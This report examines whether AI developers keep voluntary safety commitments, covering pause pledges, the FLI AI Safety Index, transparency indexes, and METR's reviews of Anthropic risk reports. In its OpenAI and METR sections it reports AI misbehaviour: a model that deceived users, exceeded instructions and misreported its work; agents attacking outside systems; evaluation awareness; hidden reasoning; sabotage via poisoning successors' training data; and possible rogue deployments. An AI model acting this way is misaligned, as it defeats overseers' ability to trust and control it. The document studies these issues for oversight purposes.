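Frontier developers made promises without penalties even before the first pause pledge. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on risks. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. None of the commitments was a promise to pause, but they are useful here because researchers have checked them company by company.

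*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. The researchers collected reports, blog posts and policies by hand and used an AI search tool to find more. They excluded leaks, press coverage and outside analyses, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

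The 16 companies averaged 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. That commitment had three indicators, so the 16 companies could have earned 48 points in total. The 17% average means the other five companies earned only eight points between them.

A zero in this scheme means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. A company might have excellent security but withhold the details so that thieves can't use them, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Some signatories barely develop models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. Apple had about five months to act before the cut-off, while the first signatories had seventeen. The yes-or-no scoring also gives a token effort the same point as a serious one.

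The ranking doesn't fit the race argument well. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which include the companies competing hardest at the frontier. If competition were the main reason that companies neglect their promises, those companies should have scored lowest. All six are also large firms with staff to write safety documents, so their scores may partly reflect how much they publish. Wang and colleagues instead emphasize that much of the wording was vague and that nobody had set up a way to monitor what companies did. They also point out that it is unclear from the public record whether companies did anything they would not have done without the commitments.

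### How people inside the companies describe the race

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI more acute. Anthropic had therefore sought a middle way of building carefully, succeeding commercially, and getting AI companies to compete on safety, which Amodei calls a race to the top.

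There is some evidence that Anthropic's framework influenced other developers. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies built comparable filters against requests for help with bioweapons. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 framework that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's. Anthropic was not the only influence, because governments were also asking for such policies, notably at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Publishing a framework is also easier than pausing, and the exceptions tied to competitors' actions spread across the industry along with the frameworks.

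By September Amodei thought a race to the top was no longer enough. He was alarmed that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since roughly the summer, and that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His essay proposes three steps to slow AI's improvement. Anthropic committed itself to only one, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two depend on coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. Amodei did not restore the promise to pause alone, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

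Employees had already made a similar request. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, dated 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people working at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They appealed to a government and not only to their own managers, which suggests they doubted that one company could usefully slow down alone. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind expressed the same view, and in September *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), also called for international coordination.

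This testimony is better evidence of what people in the industry believe than of what caused any particular decision. Those beliefs alone can drive a race, as in the stag hunt. But a company that wanted to move fast for its own reasons could give the same explanation, because blaming rivals is more comfortable than admitting impatience.

### When OpenAI held back

The best evidence against a simple race to the bottom comes from OpenAI in August and September 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

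OpenAI followed with *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so because of both Astra and the Hugging Face incident. Its largest planned run was still on hold and restarted on 28 August. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

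Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI kept the letter of its pledge. Its framework calls for a halt until the company has specified safeguards for the Critical level, yet the company continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls during August. That was arguably a breach unless the safeguards had already been specified. OpenAI's advisory group and executives make that judgement, and an auditor with access to the dates and internal documents could check it.

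The clearest case came four weeks later, on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the launch had been due in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within authorised limits and one of reporting what it had done.

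OpenAI's decision to withhold the model shows that developers do not always put speed ahead of safety, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The delay was short. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the next version, came out on 17 November, two to seven weeks after the cancelled launch would have taken place. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold the model, because customers would have noticed that it exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. A harder test would be whether a developer withholds a model that is pleasant to use but makes a rare catastrophe more likely. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other models only just passed its tests.

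Politics may also have contributed. TechSpot points out that OpenAI announced its August slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. The timing is weak evidence, though, because the hacking incident and Astra's test results were reason enough to act.

### Was competition the cause?

Anthropic says competition was not the only reason it weakened its pledge. Its thresholds also turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Slower laboratory studies were inconclusive too, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

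Companies have also relaxed parts of their frameworks without mentioning rivals. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating an early level of AI self-replication as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards because it had concluded that this level did not require them. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. It also moved nuclear weapons to a less urgent category, partly because anyone building one would still need fissile material. Better knowledge, or at least a changed opinion, is enough to explain these decisions.

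These explanations do not explain the central change in version 3.0 as well. Ambiguous thresholds are a reason to write better ones, and Anthropic did replace its lists of required safeguards with a more flexible requirement for a strong argument that risk is contained. But they do not explain why Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on its rivals, when it could have promised to pause until it had such an argument, whatever they did. Anthropic had not concluded that the danger was small, either. Seven months later, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

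Anthropic's third reason is that some safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve. It gives the example of security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND has called "currently not possible". Under an unconditional pledge, a developer that could not achieve a required safeguard would face a long pause. Anthropic finds that unacceptable mainly because other developers would carry on, so this reason also largely depends on competition.

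The political explanation is also hard to separate from competition between developers. Anthropic complains of an anti-regulatory climate in which governments have prioritized competitiveness. A law that bound every developer would have removed much of the disadvantage of pausing, and therefore much of the reason to make the promise conditional. Competition and the absence of regulation may both have been necessary for the change.

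Competition therefore probably shaped the wording of the pledges, especially Anthropic's. There is much less evidence that it changed what the developers did. Anthropic dropped its promise before having to act on it, and OpenAI slowed down under a framework that already contained an exception for careless rivals. Every frontier developer also has competitors, so none can serve as a comparison.

A less noticed part of version 3.0 may provide better evidence. It applies if Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by what others are doing. Anthropic must then explain in its risk report how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals' and how the comparison affected its decision. A reviewer with access to the unredacted report could check whether that reasoning is sound.

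## The AI Safety Index and whether public grades change companies

A developer that weakened its pause pledge risked little more than bad publicity. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gives leading AI companies letter grades in its twice-yearly AI Safety Index. The grades are meant to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

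That pressure exists only if customers, employees, investors or officials treat a company differently because of its grade. The institute has published four editions, enough to compare the grades with what companies did next. Companies have answered more of the institute's questions and published more documents, but there is much less evidence that the grades led any of them to do something expensive.

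### How the institute arrives at a grade

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. The Future of Life Institute chose them mainly by how their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard, and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators, each a specific practice or result, in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders test a model before release.
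- Current harms (9): scores on safety benchmarks, responses to serious incidents, and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4): how the company identifies risks, sets thresholds and assigns responsibility.
- Existential safety (4): plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4): legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10): published specifications, voluntary commitments, incident reports and positions on regulation.

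Most of the evidence comes from company documents, research papers and news reports. The institute also sends each company a survey about matters that companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblowing policies and how they use new models internally. The most recent survey had 35 questions.

Seven academics and nonprofit leaders then grade the companies as volunteers, using a scale that defines each letter. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), for example, an A for risk assessment required a detailed understanding of all the risks, with external verification, while an F meant that the company had not seriously engaged in risk assessment. Reviewers grade the domains they know best and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades within each domain, then averages the six domains to get an overall score, counting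 an A as 4.0, a C as 2.0 and an F as 0.

The letter grades can exaggerate small differences because the institute rounds scores down to the nearest grade. A C+ requires 2.3, so OpenAI dropped from C+ to C in Summer 2026 when its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. One reviewer can cause a drop that large, since giving a C instead of a B in a domain graded by four people lowers the overall score by 0.04.

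### Four editions of grades

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
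| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

The same three companies have led every edition, and none has scored above a C+. The average score of the six companies graded in all four editions rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, before it fell to 1.63.

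Existential safety lowers the leading companies' overall grades most. Anthropic and OpenAI had the best grade in that domain in Summer 2026, a D+. If Anthropic had earned a B there, its overall grade would have been a B-. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it "kind of jarring" that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely.

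The institute has revised its method with each edition, so differences in the scores do not cleanly reflect changes at the companies. The 2024 edition used 42 indicators, including carbon offsets, and an 85-question survey. It also lowered a company's transparency grade by one step if the company did not engage with the survey. The July 2025 edition used 33 indicators and 34 questions. The number of reviewers has gone from seven to six to eight and back to seven, though four people have served on every panel.

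OpenAI's score rose by 0.78 between the first two editions, more than any other company's. About half of that gain came from one domain, which the Future of Life Institute called transparency in 2024 and information sharing in 2025, where OpenAI went from a D- to a B. OpenAI had declined to take part in 2024 but answered the survey in 2025. The institute also moved lobbying, for which reviewers had criticised OpenAI in 2024, from this domain to governance in July 2025. OpenAI did publish more about its models and outside testing, but its grade would probably have risen somewhat even if it had published nothing new.

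Z.ai and DeepSeek gained the most in the December 2025 edition, by 0.50 and 0.65. The Future of Life Institute had just started giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American habits of voluntary disclosure. Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, had also joined the panel. The higher grades may therefore partly reflect reviewers interpreting similar evidence differently. Both companies' grades fell in the next edition, although reviewers still received the summary and Zeng remained on the panel.

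In Summer 2026 the institute added two indicators to the index's current harms category, one on serious incidents and one on military use. A company could now lose marks for conduct that earlier editions had given less attention.

### Which recommendations companies followed

Each edition of the index since July 2025 has listed ways a company could improve its score with "relatively modest effort". Comparing these lists with later editions shows which kinds of advice companies followed.

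| Recommendation | Addressed to | Position in Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the full whistleblowing policy (July 2025) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta | Anthropic had published one; Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed parts or related policies |
| Publish a safety framework (July 2025) | Z.ai, DeepSeek | Neither had |
| Strengthen the draft safety framework (July 2025) | xAI | Published a final version, whose thresholds reviewers called effectively non-binding |
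| Publish a concrete plan for controlling the advanced AI they intend to build (July 2025) | All companies | Reviewers found no credible plan |
| Answer the survey (December 2025) | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Meta did |
| Make risk thresholds more measurable (December 2025) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | The institute repeated the advice to all three |
| Reduce lobbying against state safety laws (December 2025) | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Reviewers still described both as relatively hostile to safety regulation |

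Companies mostly followed advice to disclose information, but seldom advice that would have limited what they could do later. A numerical risk threshold, for instance, would make it much easier for outsiders to tell when a company had crossed it.

Some companies also dropped practices that had earned them credit. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for not training on user data and for being the only company to test, in a trial with human participants, how much its AI helped with tasks related to biological weapons. By December the institute had raised the company's grade for risk assessment from C+ to B, even though the full report noted that Anthropic's latest assessment included no such trial and that the company now trained on user conversations by default. In Summer 2026 the reviewers found that no company had run a human trial on the flagship models being graded.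 Such trials take time and money and may produce unwelcome results, and skipping one did not prevent Anthropic from getting a higher grade.

### Why Meta rose and xAI fell

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta's rise is weak evidence that the company improved, because xAI and Z.ai, two of the companies above it, both dropped. Meta would still have come fourth if its score had stayed at 1.10.

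Meta's score did improve, though, by 0.22. It rose in four domains, most clearly in information sharing, and fell in current harms, where reviewers cited child-safety cases. Meta had published a fuller safety framework and run more internal and external tests. The Future of Life Institute offers two reasons unrelated to the grades. Reviewers noticed a shift in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after its leadership changed, and several companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union.

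The reviewers gave xAI little credit. They saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no test results on whether its models could speed up AI research. Its framework did not name anyone with authority to act when a model crossed a threshold. Reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors also counted against it, but its grade for current harms was already an F. Its grades fell most in information sharing, from C to D, and governance, from D to F.

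At the same time, Meta answered the survey for the first time, and xAI left it unanswered for the first time since the index began. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. With equal weights, going from no credit to full credit on it would change the overall score by about 0.07, far less than xAI's fall of 0.52. But the answers also provide evidence for other indicators, especially on whistleblowing. A company that stops answering may therefore lose marks on several indicators without changing its practices, which could explain some of xAI's decline.

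The 2024 survey shows that a company can be open about weak safety practices. Asked whether it had a safety team, xAI replied, "Not yet but interviews starting." Asked about internal audits, a staff member wrote that they "look around and go to various random meetings to see what's happening". xAI still received the highest transparency score of the six companies, 2.23 compared with 1.63 for Anthropic, partly because it supported a proposed California safety law and was willing to answer. The grade may be fair as a measure of openness, but a reader who saw only the letter could think it measured safety.

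### What the grades caused

The clearest effect of the index is the survey answers, since the survey would not exist without it. Two of six companies gave substantial answers in 2024, three of seven in July 2025, five of eight in December 2025 and five of nine in 2026. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both answered in December 2025 after abstaining in July. The answers have included some useful information, such as details of whistleblowing policies that Google DeepMind had not published in full.

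Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is the best candidate for a change caused by the index beyond the survey itself. The institute recommended in July 2025 that Anthropic publish the policy, noted in December that the company had promised to, and found it published by Summer 2026. This timing is consistent with an effect of the index, but California had meanwhile passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI that also protects whistleblowers. OpenAI had published its own policy before any of this, which the institute attributes to press reports about clauses that barred departing staff from criticising the company. News coverage may have put more pressure on OpenAI than a grade could.

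The timing of xAI's safety framework is even weaker evidence. The company published it after the institute had asked for a stronger version, but it had already promised a framework at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and told the institute in its 2024 survey answers that one was coming. Z.ai made the same promise in Seoul, received the same kind of grades and still had no published framework two years later.

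A better test would compare graded companies with similar ungraded ones, but the index covers nearly all the frontier developers, so there is no obvious comparison group. New entrants offer a rough substitute, since they go from having no grade to having one, but their scores have not risen steadily. Alibaba Cloud scored 0.98 the first time it was graded and 0.87 the second. DeepSeek scored 0.37, then 1.02, then 0.47. Mistral has only one grade so far.

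Internal records would be more informative. An auditor with access to board papers could see whether executives discussed the index before they approved a new policy, and whether the policy was already under way.

Press coverage of the results may also weaken the incentive. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) and eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) both have headlines about the whole industry. Such coverage may help persuade legislators, but it gives a company little reason to outdo its rivals. In the two-firm game, a penalty that falls on both firms whatever they do doesn't change either firm's reason to be fast. The grades would have to hurt a careless company more than a careful one, but some poorly graded companies still attract plenty of customers.

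### Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is older and narrower than the AI Safety Index. Researchers at Stanford University and their collaborators score developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as the wages they pay for data labour, but not on whether what they disclose is safe. When the index launched in October 2023, Rishi Bommasani, one of its creators, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that he hoped the comparison would motivate companies to improve.

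| Edition | Developers | Mean score out of 100 | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched public material |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Developers reported on themselves |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven developers reported on themselves; researchers prepared six reports |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, published six months earlier. All eight developers that appeared in both editions improved, by 19 points on average, but the gains varied widely, with AI21 Labs up 50 points and OpenAI up 1. Part of the improvement came from a new procedure in which developers filled in their own reports and could point to material that researchers had missed. Developers could also disclose information for the first time, which made them more transparent, but only because the researchers had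 asked.

The gains do not seem to have lasted. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives a mean score of 41, which is 17 points below the previous edition and only 4 above the first. (The accompanying paper's abstract gives 40.) The 17-point drop overstates the decline because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added others. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists all four among the companies that did not submit their own reports. The means alone cannot show whether the original developers disclosed less, or by how much.

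*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) placed the five Frontier Model Forum members it scored in the middle of its ranking. It suggests that major companies try to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, public scores can discourage companies from falling far behind without making them compete for the top scores. The AI Safety Index gives only mixed support for the idea that scores discourage companies from falling behind, because Meta improved from an F while xAI fell back to one.

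### Grades for restaurants, hospitals and polluters

Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, quotes Tegmark's complaint that US AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants". The best-known study of public grades is also about restaurants. In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced restaurant window cards showing an A, B or C from the latest hygiene inspection. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that inspection scores rose after the cards appeared and that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to their hygiene.

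Inspection scores could have risen only because inspectors had become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and estimated that the cards had reduced admissions by 20%. For years this was a leading example of disclosure improving safety.

Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader later re-examined the result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital records and data on illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the cards arrived, so illness would have fallen in Los Angeles anyway as the outbreak ended. The original method also showed the same apparent benefit in other Southern California counties that had not changed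 their grading. They concluded that the evidence did not show that the cards had reduced illness.

The AI Safety Index has no outcome measure equivalent to hospital admissions. If a company's grade rises, outsiders cannot check the improvement against a count of harms prevented, particularly for catastrophes that have never happened. The Los Angeles case shows that even with thousands of restaurants, a comparison region and a measurable harm, researchers can mistake a coincidence for an effect. The risk is much greater with the Index's nine companies and four editions.

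The restaurant grade cards also had advantages that the index lacks. Inspectors had been inside the kitchens, whereas the index's reviewers have mostly read the company's own documents. Customers saw the grade while choosing where to eat, but an employer choosing an AI model may never see the index.

Hospital report cards show how public grades can be gamed. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass operations by hospital and surgeon. The figures took account of how ill patients were, but doctors knew more about their patients than the statistics captured, so they could improve their results by avoiding difficult cases. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite looked for this by using records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare the two states with states that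 had no report cards.

After publication began, surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania operated on healthier patients. Patients also became better matched to hospitals, but on balance the study found higher spending and worse health, especially among sicker patients. The study covers a short period, and report cards may do more good once doctors and patients have learned to use them.

AI developers can also choose what reviewers see. A company could focus on policies that the indicators cover and neglect other work. It could also avoid a test that might reveal a dangerous capability, if missing evidence would hurt its grade less than bad evidence. Companies have stopped running human trials, which would fit this pattern, although the cost of the trials would also explain it.

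Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel found a more encouraging effect in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010). They studied several hundred large US companies and the environmental ratings that an agency called KLD sold to socially responsible investors. KLD had greatly expanded its coverage, so many companies received a first rating they had not requested, which made it easier to separate the effect of a rating from a company's existing plans. Companies that received a poor first rating later cut their toxic emissions more than other companies did. The response was stronger where improvement was cheap or where the company had more to gain, as in heavily regulated industries.

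Their findings fit some of what AI companies have done. Publishing a policy takes little effort, and Meta improved its framework while new laws were approaching. KLD's subscribers were also investors looking for companies to avoid, so a company with a poor rating could clearly lose investment. The AI Safety Index has no comparable group of users, although a large investor or government buyer could decide to use it to choose which companies to avoid.

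### Objections to the index

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, also campaigns for restrictions on AI. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. Bad grades are useful to such a campaign, and Tegmark said the July 2025 results "reveal that self-regulation simply isn't working". The institute also chooses the indicators, collects the evidence and picks the reviewers.

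Two of the 37 indicators directly reward companies for cooperating with the institute, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing its superintelligence statement. If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain equally, these two would make up about 3% of the overall score. That is too little to explain the gap between Anthropic and xAI, but the two indicators give companies an easy reason to dismiss the grades, and the institute could remove them without losing much.

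The institute replies that independent reviewers assign the grades and that it selects them for expertise and the absence of conflicts of interest. It publishes the evidence, so a company can point out errors. It also draws on outside work, including safety benchmarks from Stanford and a set of indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates safety frameworks. This is a fairly good defence against the charge that the institute favours particular companies, but a weaker one against the suspicion that it chose a standard no company would meet. The reviewers include several prominent critics of the industry, and a different panel might have given every company a higher grade. But a panel that was equally harsh to every company would still rank them correctly, and a company that cares about its reputation relative to its rivals should care about the ranking.

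Another problem is that reviewers have discretion over weights, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential so that they can be candid. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a C came from seven reviewers who agreed or from a split between Bs and Ds. The written comments show that reviewers sometimes disagree. When little was known about a company's treatment of whistleblowers, some thought there was not much to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation.

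Fixed weights would make the calculation easier to follow, but somebody would have to choose them, and companies could work out which indicators earned the most marks for the least effort. The institute acknowledges a tension between using experts' judgement and keeping grades consistent. Publishing the range of grades in each domain, without naming the experts, would let readers see how closely they agreed.

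Critics could also object that the index rewards what companies write more than what they do. In Summer 2026, Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat from its pause pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers credited the new framework for its detailed definitions and its provision for outside review. Meta's grade rose too, although the panel faulted it for weakening its own pledge. Under this grading, a company could give up an important promise and still raise its grade by writing a more thorough document.

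The institute does grade some conduct. The current harms domain includes test results and serious incidents. Meta lost marks for governance because it enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company. Reviewers also compared what executives said about safety with how their companies lobbied. These checks work best when someone outside the company has already found out what happened, through a lawsuit, a leak or a benchmark.

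For much of the rest, the institute has to assume that companies report truthfully. It also leaves out some important practices because companies rarely disclose them. One is how much a company spends to protect its model weights from theft, so a developer could halve that spending and keep the same grade.

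## METR's written reviews of developers' risk reports

Since 2025 METR, which relies on donations, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and checked their arguments against unpublished internal evidence. The AI Safety Index, by contrast, is based mostly on what companies publish. Because METR has looked mostly at one developer over thirteen months, readers can follow what happened to a criticism after METR made it.

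METR agreed with Anthropic every time that the risk was low. It often disagreed with the reasoning.

| Review | Access | METR's conclusion | Redactions | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, an internal review, answers to questions | Risk very low, with some weak arguments | Few, and justified | Revised the report and largely agreed |
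| March 2026: report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other internal material | Risk very low but not negligible; several supporting claims weak | Five passages in the public version | Sent METR a revised report |
| May 2026: automated research, in the February report | Non-public material, some of it from the previous review | Risk very low, but the report did not establish this | None that METR commented on | Planned a revision |
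| May 2026: Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Strongest internal models and information on how staff used and monitored them | AI agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones | Some supporting detail | All four approved what METR could disclose |
| October 2026: misalignment, in the August report | The internal version of the report only | Risk low, mainly because capabilities were limited | None in the review | Commented on the draft and vetoed nothing |
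| November 2026: AI-accelerated research at Anthropic | Eleven weeks inside, internal data, about 15 interviews | Progress about twice as fast as before; risk from July's models low | Most of the most informative evidence | Declared its own threshold met five days later |

### What the pilot review changed

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of its first such report on 20 August 2025, and both sides revised their documents until late October. The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this might happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also claimed more generally that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

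According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR began by asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. Several concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which developers read for signs of bad intentions. If training punishes suspicious reasoning, however, a model may learn to leave it out while still acting on it. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

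Few outside assessments show such a direct link between a question and a correction. The error also mattered to the argument, because the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning depends partly on that reasoning being honest.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant. The difference is only a rough count of Anthropic's corrections, because METR added some issues after the earlier draft and Anthropic resolved others that METR had raised only in conversation.

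The exercise may have changed how Anthropic trains its models, as well as the report. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that what they had learned supported changes to training intended to make the models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. But they credited the drafting process and an internal review team as well as METR, and "supported" could mean that the changes were already under way.

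METR still had to trust much of what Anthropic told it, as in an AAL-1 audit. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power it had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but had done only one such interview before publishing. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

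### Two reviews of the same report

The pilot review mostly describes the problems that remained after Anthropic's corrections. In March 2026 METR instead published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, the original dated 11 February and a revision sent on 3 March, with an appendix on the differences between them. It recommended that readers start with the review of the original. In May it again published an original and an updated review, this time of a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report.

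Publishing both reviews gives the developer a reason to write a careful draft and to fix it afterwards. If METR published only the second review, a developer could submit a careless draft, let METR find the mistakes, and receive a fairly clean assessment of the corrected version. If METR published only the first, the developer would get no public credit for corrections.

It also makes the reviewer's influence easier to see than the AI Safety Index's, because the change comes within weeks, in the document that METR criticised. But the method misses earlier advice, such as the informal comments a few METR staff made on drafts of the pilot report before the official review began. Because it records only changes to a document, it also can't show whether Anthropic improved a safeguard or only the description of it.

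The May review shows that a revision can leave much unresolved. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, citing a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and noted that its own earlier research had found people's answers to similar surveys poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR added that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate AI research well before fully automating it. This possibility became important six months later.

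The miscount was easy to correct, but the larger problem was not. In its updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the original report alone. It agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared, including METR's own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

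In a similar case in March, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it exists only because Anthropic had already released the model, so a review that depends on it comes too late to affect the decision to release.

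METR has objected over several rounds of review that Anthropic's models may recognise alignment tests as tests and behave better because of it, which is called evaluation awareness. In 2025 METR thought Anthropic was overconfident that Opus 4 had not done this. In March 2026 evaluation awareness was part of METR's main disagreement with Anthropic, and METR recommended investigating it more deeply. METR had also seen minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. By August, Anthropic had not solved the problem but had become more open about it, listing among the limitations of its own risk report that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

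### Four companies in one report

For the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. It expected that to change substantially within months.

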